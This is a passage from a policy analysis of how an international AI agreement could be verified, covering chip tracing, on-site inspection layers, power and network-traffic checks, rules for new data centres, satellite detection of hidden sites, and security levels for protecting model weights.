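Smuggling gives some idea of how hard it is to trace chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's computing power. Even the top of the range is under 1% of the 200 million in the scenario, so today's missing chips could fall within the plan's estimate. But their share is small mainly because the world total grows so much in the scenario, not because anyone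 has found them.

A new site avoids most of this trouble, because inspectors can follow its chips from the factory. (Finding sites that nobody declared is a separate problem.)

### Six ways to check a site

According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors have to confirm that a data centre's declared uses follow the rules and that it has no undeclared uses. The paper covers only operations that use thousands of chips for several months. It describes six "layers" of evidence, each of which could in principle be enough by itself.

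| Layer | How it works | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps traces of its own activity for confidential analysis | Some versions are common; using them for inspection needs research | Inspectors must trust whoever made the chip |
| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs research | The strongest versions require redesigned hardware |
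| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals | Meters exist; the analysis needs research | Predictions are not yet precise enough |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready | Depends on how many people are in on the secret, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Ready | People can lie |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | In use | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

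According to the paper, people could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. An early agreement would therefore have to rely heavily on staff, spies and ordinary physical inspection.

### From the drawings to the last rack

In an example with two countries, one hosts a new 100 MW data centre and the other sends inspectors. The owner declares 50,000 GB200 chips, equivalent to 125,000 H100s, in about 700 racks.

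The host first discloses the location, floor plans, power and cooling connections and planned number of chips, and it has to do this early. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, once let states wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, but in the 1990s it began asking for designs as soon as a state decided to build. The old rule would work badly for data centres too. If construction went at the pace of Abilene, where racks arrived in the last 150 days of the build, the rule would let inspectors in about two months after work started, when the builders may already have buried cables and pipes.

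The inspectors then look for hidden rooms by comparing the building with the drawings, a step nuclear inspectors call design information verification. A room with 1% of the site's chips would need only seven racks and could fit in a double garage, so a quick tour might miss it. But it would also need about a megawatt of power and liquid cooling, so the inspectors should follow every large cable and pipe to its end. They should also measure each room and compare the inside of the building with the outside. A laser scan of the empty halls gives them a baseline for later visits. All of this is possible now, given enough trained people.

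Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories make them. Auditors at the factory can record the serial numbers and seal the crates, and inspectors at the site can check the seals and sample the serial numbers, much as in an export inspection. This chain of custody is also practical today. It's harder to know whether a chip made in a rival's factory contains something that the design doesn't show. Inspectors could check by scanning the chip's physical layout and proving that it matches the published design, but Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem.

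Cameras then monitor the doors and loading bays, and numbered seals show whether anyone has opened a rack. Inspectors already use both at nuclear sites. But a data centre needs frequent repairs. At the 0.45% annual replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, staff would replace about 225 of the 50,000 chips a year, or four a week, and would have to break a seal each time. Someone has to record every broken seal and keep the old chip for the inspectors. Tamper-proof enclosures for whole servers would be better, but engineers still have to design them.

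### Matching the power to the chips

Once the site is running, the inspectors can check whether its electricity use is consistent with the declared chips. They put their own meters on the cables that feed the server halls, so the readings exclude the cooling plant.

Suppose each chip accounts for 2 kilowatts of the load when busy and 0.6 when idle. The operator declares that all 50,000 chips trained a model for 600 of the month's 720 hours and were idle for the other 120.

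- Busy: 50,000 × 2 kW × 600 hours = 60 gigawatt-hours
- Idle: 50,000 × 0.6 kW × 120 hours = 3.6 gigawatt-hours
- Expected total: 63.6 gigawatt-hours
- Meter reading: 67.2 gigawatt-hours

The extra 3.6 gigawatt-hours, spread over 720 hours, is a steady 5 MW. That would run 2,500 undeclared chips at full speed all month.

A mismatch between the site's predicted and measured power use might come from undeclared chips or from an error in the prediction. If inspectors can only predict power use to within 5%, an operator could run about 2,200 undeclared chips without the power readings revealing them. At 1%, the number falls to about 440. Meters are accurate enough for this check, but predicting how much power a given AI job should take is still a research problem.

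Power readings also miss two kinds of cheating. An operator could swap the declared chips for Rubin chips, which do nearly three times as much computing per megawatt, so inspectors also need to check serial numbers. The operator could also lie about efficiency. If the chips sustain 40% of their peak speed but the operator declares 30%, a quarter of the computing is hidden and uses no extra electricity. That quarter could repeat Grok 4's training run in about eight months, compared with two months for the whole site.

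### Fingerprinting the traffic

To catch an operator that uses declared chips for undeclared work, inspectors need evidence of what the chips are computing. They can get some of it from the network.

Network traffic is easiest to tap where the site connects to the outside world. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps there would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's upfront cost. For a 100 MW site, that is under $380,000. Traffic between racks is much heavier, and Cankaya expects taps inside the site would have to start small and expand in phases.

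Inspectors don't need to read the traffic or keep a copy. They can record a fingerprint of it, known as a hash: a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the data. The process would go roughly like this:

1. The tap divides the traffic into segments and computes a hash of each one. The inspectors keep the hashes.
2. The operator stores the traffic itself and declares which job produced each segment.
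3. The inspectors pick segments at random. The operator gives the stored data to a small, separate cluster, which checks it against the hashes.
4. That cluster reruns the job with the declared model, code and inputs. If the output doesn't match, something in the declaration was wrong.

The operator cannot rewrite its records afterwards, because the hashes would no longer match. The inspectors need to rerun only a small sample of segments. If they check one in 1,000, an operator with 3,000 false segments has a 5% chance of avoiding detection (0.999^3,000). Each segment has to be small, though, or 3,000 of them could add up to a useful amount of training.

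The rerun also has to give exactly the same answer. AI chips often produce slightly different results each time because they add numbers in a different order. The technology to prevent this looks close to ready, since two AI developers, DeepSeek and Thinking Machines, already train models with software that keeps the order the same. Thinking Machines puts the loss of speed at about 5%.

It is less clear who should control the cluster that does the reruns. If the inspecting country builds it, the host will worry about leaks. Physical isolation might limit secret transmissions to around a kilobit a second. At that rate, leaking the weights of a trillion-parameter model would take about 250 years, but leaking a ten-page, 30-kilobyte description of a new training method would take four minutes.

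If the host controls the cluster, the inspectors cannot read the code it runs, but they could require that every output be reproducible from a fixed model, a small input and a limited amount of computing. Answering a user's question would pass this test, while training on a trillion tokens (fragments of words) would normally fail because it takes about a million times as much input as even a very long question. Researchers have not yet shown that the test would still detect training split into small pieces.

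Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, may eventually let an operator prove to inspectors that it ran the declared model without revealing the model. In one small experiment, producing the proof took over a million times as long as the computation it covered. This overhead might be acceptable if inspectors asked for a proof of only one output in a billion, although proofs for long conversations could require thousands of times more computation.

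A site that only runs models could have a simpler safeguard. Plan A would remove the fast network between racks, which training needs for exchanging updates but answering questions mostly doesn't. If each rack could then send only 10 megabytes a second, sending a full update to a trillion-parameter model would take about 28 hours. An operator training in secret could compress the updates and send them less often. With the methods used for Covenant-72B, a model trained over slow connections, that might reduce the slowdown to about tenfold. But Covenant-72B's training linked only 20 copies of the model, and a frontier site would need thousands, so the real slowdown is uncertain.

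### After the site opens

Inspectors would have to return repeatedly because the chips will change. On each visit, they could count the racks, check the seals against the repair log, and repeat the laser scan to look for new walls. Short notice helps because seven racks are harder to remove in a day than in a month.

Inspectors can also talk to the staff. Suppose 50 people know about a secret data hall, and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 64%. With ten people it drops to 18%, and a government could lower it further by picking its ten most loyal engineers. Whistleblower programmes therefore work best when cheating takes a large team. The other checks can make that team larger, because faking the power readings, the repair log and the network records takes more accomplices.

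Some proposals also include periodically wiping each rack's memory so that an operator could not build up the results of forbidden training. In an early test by the engineering company Amodo Design, a wipe took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched. One person working on Plan A's verification thinks that placing the storage drives outside the rack could cut the time to under an hour.

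### Why AI needs its own buildings, away from the army

These checks work much better in a building used only for AI. Suppose the 100 MW site shared its meters with 40 MW of ordinary cloud servers, whose load varies by 10% with customer demand. That 4 MW variation is enough to run 2,000 GB200 chips, and inspectors could not tell from the meter whether the power was going to customers or to hidden chips. The ordinary servers might also hold bank records or hospital files, which no government would let a rival's inspectors copy in order to rerun the computations.

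Military work is harder to inspect. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, finds that detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons face severe political challenges. A data centre is easier to regulate than a drone because it stays in one place, unless it's inside a military base. An inspector who came to count racks there would also see the base's guards, vehicles and routines.

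American policy is making international inspection harder. The United States would presumably never admit Chinese inspectors to a Top Secret campus on an Army base, or to the data centre planned at Savannah River. A government that wants to keep the option of an inspection agreement should put its frontier sites on civilian land and run its secret military work in smaller, separate buildings. The agreement would then have to limit the chips in those buildings, and the rival government would have to rely mostly on chip records and its own spies to enforce that limit.

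### The espionage objection

MIRI acknowledges in its draft that verification could leak sensitive information. Deciding in advance what inspectors may see would partly address this risk. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can cover sensitive equipment and switch off computer screens during some inspections. A data centre could do the same, and could give inspectors hashes of data instead of the data itself. Baker and colleagues also propose that both countries vet the monitoring devices. These measures should protect model weights fairly well, but they would protect a clever training method much less well, for the reason given in the four-minute calculation above.

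Plan A proposes a more radical solution, making AI research public so that there are fewer secrets to steal. American companies would lose much of their lead, and many people in Washington would consider that reason enough to refuse.

A government could also use the taps to spy on its own citizens. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that in Plan A nearly everyone relies on AI for nearly everything, and governments can read most of the traffic. According to the critique, the plan allows up to 100 billion H100-equivalents of computing with no promise to delete users' data, 100 million with a partial promise, and 100,000 with a full one. At those limits, about 99.9% of the computing would have no such protection. One of the plan's authors replied that it would still work with a much larger private share, and that surveillance would be worse under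 the alternatives. The designers could change the limits to allow a larger private share, but the comparison with alternatives doesn't help someone who objects to the taps themselves. Fingerprinting would be better than access to readable text here too, though the reruns would still expose some conversations.

### Waiting for the equipment

Alexander thinks the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready. Baker and colleagues give no such estimate, and list unsolved problems in chips, taps, sensors and tamper-proofing. In two years, the record for computing power at one site would grow about elevenfold.

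Governments can already check drawings, seal racks and interview staff. They can also require each new building to leave space for taps, so that adding them later would be inconvenient but wouldn't require rebuilding. The Oxford report also argues that early research can make future agreements cheaper and less risky for the countries that join.

A government could first test the verification equipment at home. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that someone still has to build the verification devices and that the United States should start by regulating its own companies, according to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). A lease or licence for one American site could require a tap at the boundary and meters on the server halls. American red teams could then try to cheat them, with no foreign inspectors involved. If they succeeded, the government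 would learn of the weakness before a treaty depended on the equipment.

### When the two sides disagree

The critique on LessWrong objects that Plan A includes almost nothing about what would happen if all the equipment worked and American inspectors found a Chinese company training a model in a way that frightened them. In one episode of the scenario, the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi gives in. Each country could also wreck the other's computing, and might do so over an unrelated dispute. The critic doubts that either government would sign up without a procedure for settling disputes. Plan A's author replied that nobody had yet proposed a better one, and that even a loose arrangement would be better than the present situation. That may be right, but it gives a government little basis for deciding whether to let the inspectors in.

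Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that inspection can establish what each side has, but cannot settle who keeps the lead or who may enter sites linked to the military. Friedman also argues that Plan A's offer to China of access to algorithms and time to catch up would make the deal attractive in Beijing and unacceptable in Washington. China might not want the deal either, if it expects to catch up anyway. The plan's author accepts this, but notes that whichever country is falling behind will have more reason to want a deal.

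The plan's modellers seem to worry more about politics than about hidden chips. They estimate about a 10% chance that, before 2040, a covert project reaches AI better than the top human experts without being detected, and about a 50% chance that the deal collapses or badly degrades by then.

Current diplomatic efforts are still far from whitesites. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw room for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks. Days later, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and set up a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Britain wants to go further with its proposed Manchester Compact, which would include independent checks. "Independent checks" could mean anything from an audit of a company's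 test results to on-site inspection by foreign inspectors.

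## How much computing rules for new sites would cover, and how hidden sites are found

Permits and leases mostly bind new data centres. In most industries, rules for new sites would take decades to cover much of the total, but AI computing is growing so fast that they could in theory cover more than half of the world's total within a year. In practice it would probably take longer, mainly because data centres take time to build and new chips also go into existing buildings.

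### From growth rate to coverage

If a rule takes effect today and the world's AI computing doubles every T months, the total after t months will be 2^(t/T) times today's. Today's exempt computing will then make up 2^(−t/T) of the total, and the regulated share will be the rest, 1 − 2^(−t/T).

According to the latest published figure, from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024. This is the growth rate of sales, but if sales keep growing at this rate, the installed stock will eventually grow at the same rate. With T = 9, the regulated share is 60% after one year and 84% after two.

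The stock grew somewhat faster in 2025, when it tripled, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Growth could also slow. Quarterly sales were growing about sixfold a year in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, though they are not statistically significant.

| Assumptions | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
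|---|---|---|---|
| Computing doubles every 9 months | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| Computing triples every year, as in 2025 | 67% | 89% | 96% |
| Computing doubles every 18 months | 37% | 60% | 75% |
| 9 months, and 30% of new chips go into exempt buildings | 42% | 59% | 66% |
| 9 months, and the rule covers only sites that get permits after it starts | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Both of the last two | 0% | 0% | 42% |

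### New chips in old buildings

The top three rows assume that every new chip goes into a new building, which is too optimistic. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of IT load, and projects 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. Computing would grow about 4.5-fold while power grew by two-thirds. If the newer chips end up evenly spread across the site, the original 237 MW will hold about 542,000 H100-equivalents. Roughly half of the growth in computing would then need no extra power, and so perhaps no new grid connection or generator permit. The other half would need an expansion, which a rule could treat as a new site.

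The 30% in the table is only an illustration, but the true share limits how much computing the rules can cover. If it is 30%, the regulated share can never exceed 70%.

Construction time matters more at first. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a project in the United States takes about 24 months from approval to first operation, so a rule that applies only to new permits would cover almost nothing for two years. A rule that applies when the operator installs the chips would avoid this delay and also cover chips that companies have already bought but not installed. By the end of 2025, companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI roughly estimates that only about 16 million were running.

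Retiring chips has little direct effect on the regulated share. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips from its totals, because the last two years of shipments would make up most of the stock even if chips lasted for ever. If a fifth of today's chips were gone in two years, the regulated share would rise from 84% to 87%. But each retired chip frees power and cooling for a newer one in the same exempt building, so faster retirement could easily reduce coverage overall.

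### Coverage of the largest sites

A rule for new sites would affect frontier training more than its share of all computing suggests. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 1 set the record for a single site in September 2024, with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 now has almost 15 times as many. If the record keeps doubling every seven months, Colossus 2's current capacity will be about 9% of the record in two years, and most of the sites above it will be new or greatly expanded. The rule would have to cover expansions too, since Colossus 1 broke its own record in February 2025 by doubling in size.

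Much of the computing a general rule would cover has little to do with frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Much of the rest goes to things like recommending videos and advertisements.

### Splitting a project or moving it abroad

A developer that wants 180 MW could avoid a 100 MW threshold by building two 90 MW sites. A regulator could prevent this by adding up the capacity of neighbouring buildings, as Epoch AI does for its statistics. Epoch AI generally counts buildings less than about 10 km apart as one data centre if they share a hardware owner or an operator, whether or not a network joins them. A regulator could copy that definition, but it would need to add shared tenants, because otherwise two landlords could each build half a site for the same customer.

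Developers can also split a project into stages, applying for 90 MW now and the rest later. This can be legitimate, since most very large sites open in stages. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) notes that companies do not always make the stages clear when they announce a project. A threshold should therefore apply to the full planned size, with a new check whenever the plan grows.

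Careful drafting is less able to stop developers from moving abroad. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. If that continues, an American rule for new sites would cover at most 61% of the world's computing after two years, instead of 84%. A stricter rule might also lower the American share, although a developer that leaves still needs chips and may need export approval to get them.

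Requiring owners to report on all their sites, old or new, at home or abroad, would cover computing faster than a rule for new sites. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A reporting duty on those five alone would cover more computing on its first day than a rule for new sites would after a year. It would still miss Colossus 2, the largest site, so the duty would have to include other owners too.

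### How Epoch AI measures a site from outside

Anyone with a modest budget can already learn a lot about large sites. Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centres with a combined IT load of 15.7 gigawatts. It put its coverage at 46% of the world's operating AI computing on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because nobody knows the world total exactly.

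The researchers find candidates in news reports, company announcements and satellite images. An AI data centre can look like a warehouse, so they look for three things around it: cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation. They then estimate its size roughly as follows:

1. They count the cooling units and measure the fans. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two fans each, 5.5 metres across.
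2. A statistical model, built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts this into cooling capacity. For the Omaha building it gives 210.5 MW, almost exactly what the water flow in a permit document implies.
3. They divide by an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies, which leaves the IT load.
4. They infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying about a quarter before the site opened, and work out how many chips the power could support.

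They compare several sources where they can. For each building at Abilene, they had six estimates of total power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

About 80% of Epoch AI's estimates of IT load should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. A site estimated at 100 MW would therefore probably have a true load between 71 and 140 MW. This is precise enough to distinguish a frontier site from a medium-sized one, but not to show whether a developer has gone slightly over a threshold. Estimates of computing power are even less certain when the researchers have to guess the type of chip.

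The method sometimes fails badly. The model's first estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin was 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet a single building can house tens of thousands of AI chips.

Coverage may also get harder to increase. The project began in November 2025 by covering 13 American sites and about 15% of the world's computing. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and 44%, according to Epoch AI. The next 13 sites added only two percentage points, presumably because most of the largest sites were already included and the world's total computing kept growing.

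### Ajman and Colossus

Observers can also use satellite images to check a developer's claims. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit better known for tracking nuclear weapons, follows two sites.

In October 2024 the Emirati company Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A free satellite image from the day before confirms this. Khazna's later statements were less reliable. On 21 April 2025 it reported that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations. The steel frame was still incomplete in August, though the company may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna first said it would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but in April 2025 it gave December 2026 for the first phase,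 which fits the images much better.

Aerial photographs revealed a permit conflict at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis. In 2024 xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from a hired plane in spring 2025 showed 35. The Federation of American Scientists thinks a satellite could also have counted them. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and in July 2025 it got approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October shows 12.

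In both cases people already knew where to look, and the evidence was large and outdoors. The report finds that images are better for following construction than for finding an unknown site or monitoring one in operation. Images taken before the roof goes on are worth keeping, because the foundations may show how many rows of racks the builders plan to install.

### How small a site can be

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three jobs: controlling the chips in monitored sites, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding undeclared sites. They argue that as the sites that matter get smaller, finding undeclared ones is the first job to become impossible. A small undeclared site looks like thousands of ordinary buildings. Chips in monitored sites are as easy to control in a small cluster as in a large one, and new chips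 can still be tracked because only a handful of companies make advanced chips.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What shows from outside | Ordinary sites that look similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building this small | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, plus cryptocurrency mines and factories |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 data centres |
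| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; the whole cluster fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, and millions of medium-sized businesses |

The data-centre counts come from a 2023 study, so the numbers are probably higher now. They also depend on what information the searcher has. Someone with only electricity records would have trouble telling a 10 MW cluster from a paper mill, but a satellite image would usually show which it was. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A 10 MW cluster fits into about 2,000 square metres, and a row of cooling towers beside a building that small would look unusual.

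The evidence for a limit at 10 MW is thin. It comes from one experiment, in which software that sorts satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below it, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Four misses cannot show exactly where detection fails, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better.

These estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide. A determined government could disguise a larger site or put it somewhere satellites cannot see. Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although the upper end would be difficult. They use sales records to estimate a ceiling. Of about 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold, researchers could trace 15.7 million to an owner, and could probably trace much of the rest. That leaves roughly a million untraced, which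 would equal about two-thirds of Colossus 2 if one owner had somehow collected them all.

Whether a 10 MW limit is good enough depends on the rule. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about two years to repeat Grok 4's training run, and one of 1,000 would need about 20 years. A rule about frontier training can therefore still work today if some sites are missed, but missed sites will matter more as better methods reduce the computing needed for a dangerous model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty is much stricter and would require monitoring from 16 H100s upwards. Satellites can't detect sites that small, so the treaty would have to rely on chip records, declarations and informants.

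### What a disclosure duty would add

Outside observers can estimate a large site's power and follow its construction, but they mostly have to guess which chips it holds and who uses them. Epoch AI knows who owns the Omaha site, for example, but still marks its listing of Google DeepMind as the user "speculative". If Google replaced the chips there with newer ones, computing per megawatt could rise 2.7-fold with little visible change in photographs. A short form listing the number and type of chips, updated after each replacement, would be far more accurate than an estimate based on images of the roof.

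Disclosure would also help with sites between 10 and 100 MW. Most are probably visible in satellite images, but Epoch AI concentrates on larger sites and warns that the smaller ones could add up to a lot of computing. If every data centre above 10 MW had to register, officials could compare the register with satellite images and electricity records. They would then need to investigate only the unregistered sites that looked like data centres, perhaps dozens instead of a thousand. This works best within one country, where officials can get the electricity records and visit the sites.

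A developer could still lie on the form. Satellite or aerial photographs would probably reveal a false opening date or a large understatement of power, since they have already shown Khazna's unfinished steelwork and xAI's extra turbines. Inspectors should spend most of their time checking for false chip counts and undeclared tenants, which photographs would not reveal.

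## What security conditions would demand, and where disclosure helps attackers

Inspectors need a standard to check a data centre's security against. Most proposals start from the five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024) interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. Each level is defined by the kind of attacker that a system at that level could probably stop.

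### The five levels

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Two-step login, regular software updates, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access to the weights, software that lets staff use them without copying them, two independent layers of security |
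| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage for weights, hardware limits on outgoing data, vetted investors, four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, extremely reliable suppliers, eight layers |

Each security level includes the requirements of the levels below it. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins, and a defence against one does little against the others. FedRAMP High, the baseline that Biden's order set for computing hardware on federal sites, is only one of the SL4 requirements, so a site could meet it and still fall well short of SL4.

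A regulator also can't simply write "must meet SL4" into a licence. RAND says its lists are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and the experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also wanted to limit access to the weights to the low tens of people, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

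### From levels to specifications

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to turn SL5 into building and network requirements. It is a March 2026 draft, written for a nonprofit task force that includes security staff from leading AI developers. The draft's threat model is an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and several years.

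The draft puts every system that handles the weights inside a "weight enclave", which must fit within one facility. A wider research network with no internet connection surrounds the enclave. Only tested and signed code can run in the enclave, so researchers must do their trial and error outside it. A physical limit on outgoing data protects the weights even if the other defences fail, and anything too large for that limit must travel on encrypted drives. This could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, which Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question.

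Two parts of the draft would need to change before a government could use it as a security condition. The draft lets the company decide which of its models need SL5 protection, and it lets the company's own security chief accredit the building. A licence would need to define which models are covered and require an assessor who doesn't work for the company.

In 2024, RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that developers could now build an SL5 facility with proven technology, if it only runs finished models. The design relies on fixed software, restricted physical access and data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Those restrictions might suit an emergency service or an intelligence agency, but they would be very hard to accept at a frontier training site, where engineers change the code all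 the time.

The US government is at an earlier stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft published in July 2026, compares threats with existing protections and offers basic recommendations. The draft is voluntary for private companies, but *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, warns that NIST documents often become what regulators expect. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop (NIST, 2026) lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 draft and a framework from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. SL4 does not appear to have its own specification yet, which is awkward because it is the level meant to stop everyday state hacking.

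General security standards leave gaps that these documents would have to fill. According to Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), the general standards assume an operator can inspect traffic as it enters and leaves, but most traffic in a training cluster runs between chips inside the building. They also don't adequately cover checkpoints, the copies of a partly trained model that developers save in case a run crashes. Someone who steals a checkpoint has the model as it stood when that copy was saved.

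### What has to be in the drawings

| Measure | When to decide | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Location, fences and outer perimeter | Before choosing the site | Building owner |
| Sealed rooms without windows, two-door entrances, separate secure and ordinary zones | Before construction | Building owner |
| Shielding against radio emissions, filtered power | Before construction | Building owner |
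| Security features inside AI chips | While the manufacturer is designing the chip | Whoever buys the chips, often the tenant |
| Trusted makers of power, cooling and server parts | Before placing orders | Owner and tenant |
| Extra guards, logging, software updates, test attacks | At any time | Owner and tenant |
| Staff vetting | Before each person gets access, then regularly | Owner and tenant, each for its own staff |
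| Rules on who and what can use the weights | Before training | Tenant |
| Screening training data for hidden attacks | Before the data enters the network | Tenant |

Shielding shows why timing matters. Electronic equipment gives off faint signals that can reveal what it is processing. For racks that handle protected weights, the SL5 draft requires shielding that cuts these signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. It also calls for shielding around the whole secure area. Every pipe and cable that enters must leave that barrier intact, and a liquid-cooled AI hall has many pipes. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that building such features in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding them later, and is sometimes the only option. A Lava Labs analysis described in SecurityWeek similarly warns companies not to use their existing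 data centres as a blueprint for AI sites.

Vetting can wait until the building is finished, but it affects daily work. Under the SL5 draft, two people with the highest internal clearance must be present whenever anyone is in a secure zone, and everyone else needs an escort. At the replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, staff at a hypothetical site with 500 MW of IT load and 250,000 GB200 chips would swap about 1,100 chips a year, or three a day, each time under supervision. Thiergart and colleagues also think companies may need the government's help to vet people well enough.

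A single security condition on the building permit would therefore miss much of what the table lists. The permit could cover the rooms, shielding and zones, and a later approval before the chips go in could cover guards, vetting and software. The tenant would also need its own duties, as with Singapore's licence.

The authority could also require a building that is ready for SL5 but accept SL3 when it opens. This would follow the approach of the SL5 task force, which wants developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. The developer would pay early for walls and shielding but could keep its normal way of working until its models became dangerous enough to justify the change.

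### Costs and delays

Published cost estimates are scarce. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls for at least $2 billion of extra spending on cyber and physical defences across all American AI data centres by 2030. That is about a tenth of the $19 billion that the 500 MW site alone would cost at Epoch AI's rates, so it could hardly pay for SL5 at every frontier site. It is probably better read as the cost of fixing basic weaknesses.

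Delay might cost more than materials. If Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate for a 100 MW site scales up in proportion, each month of delay at the 500 MW site would cost roughly $220 million. Shielding may add little time if the architect plans it from the start, but tearing out a finished hall to install it could take months. Secure chips take even longer, because manufacturers need years to design new features and one buyer may have little influence over them. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to develop the missing technology, so that the first developer to need it would not bear the full cost.

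### Weaknesses at existing sites

In November 2024, two founders of the consultancy Gladstone AI toured a large AI data centre with former special forces and intelligence personnel. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports that security was very uneven. The site had careful protections against some threats, such as visitors photographing the data halls, but neglected others. The group identified a physical attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 that could disable the $2 billion site. The site's own security lead thought repairs would take at least six months. Simple, inexpensive additions could block the cheapest versions of the attack.

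The visit covered one site, and the published report redacts the details, so outsiders cannot check how common the weakness is. Harris and Harris also argue for a government-backed superintelligence project, which gives them a reason to stress how bad private security is. But the repair estimate came from the person responsible for the building, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

They trace the unevenness to how operators choose security measures. Requirements usually come from customer contracts, so a site protects whatever its customers thought to ask for. A government condition could set a common minimum. It would need input from people who have planned real attacks, because the visitors asked questions that ordinary audits skip, such as who made the fire alarms.

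Later work points to more basic failures. SemiAnalysis' *Most Neoclouds Suck at Security* describes five recurring problems among "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips, and first urges operators to update their software. RAND expects regular updates even at SL1, its lowest security level. The American Security Project says no federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data centre, although industry surveys find insider breaches five times as common as external ones.

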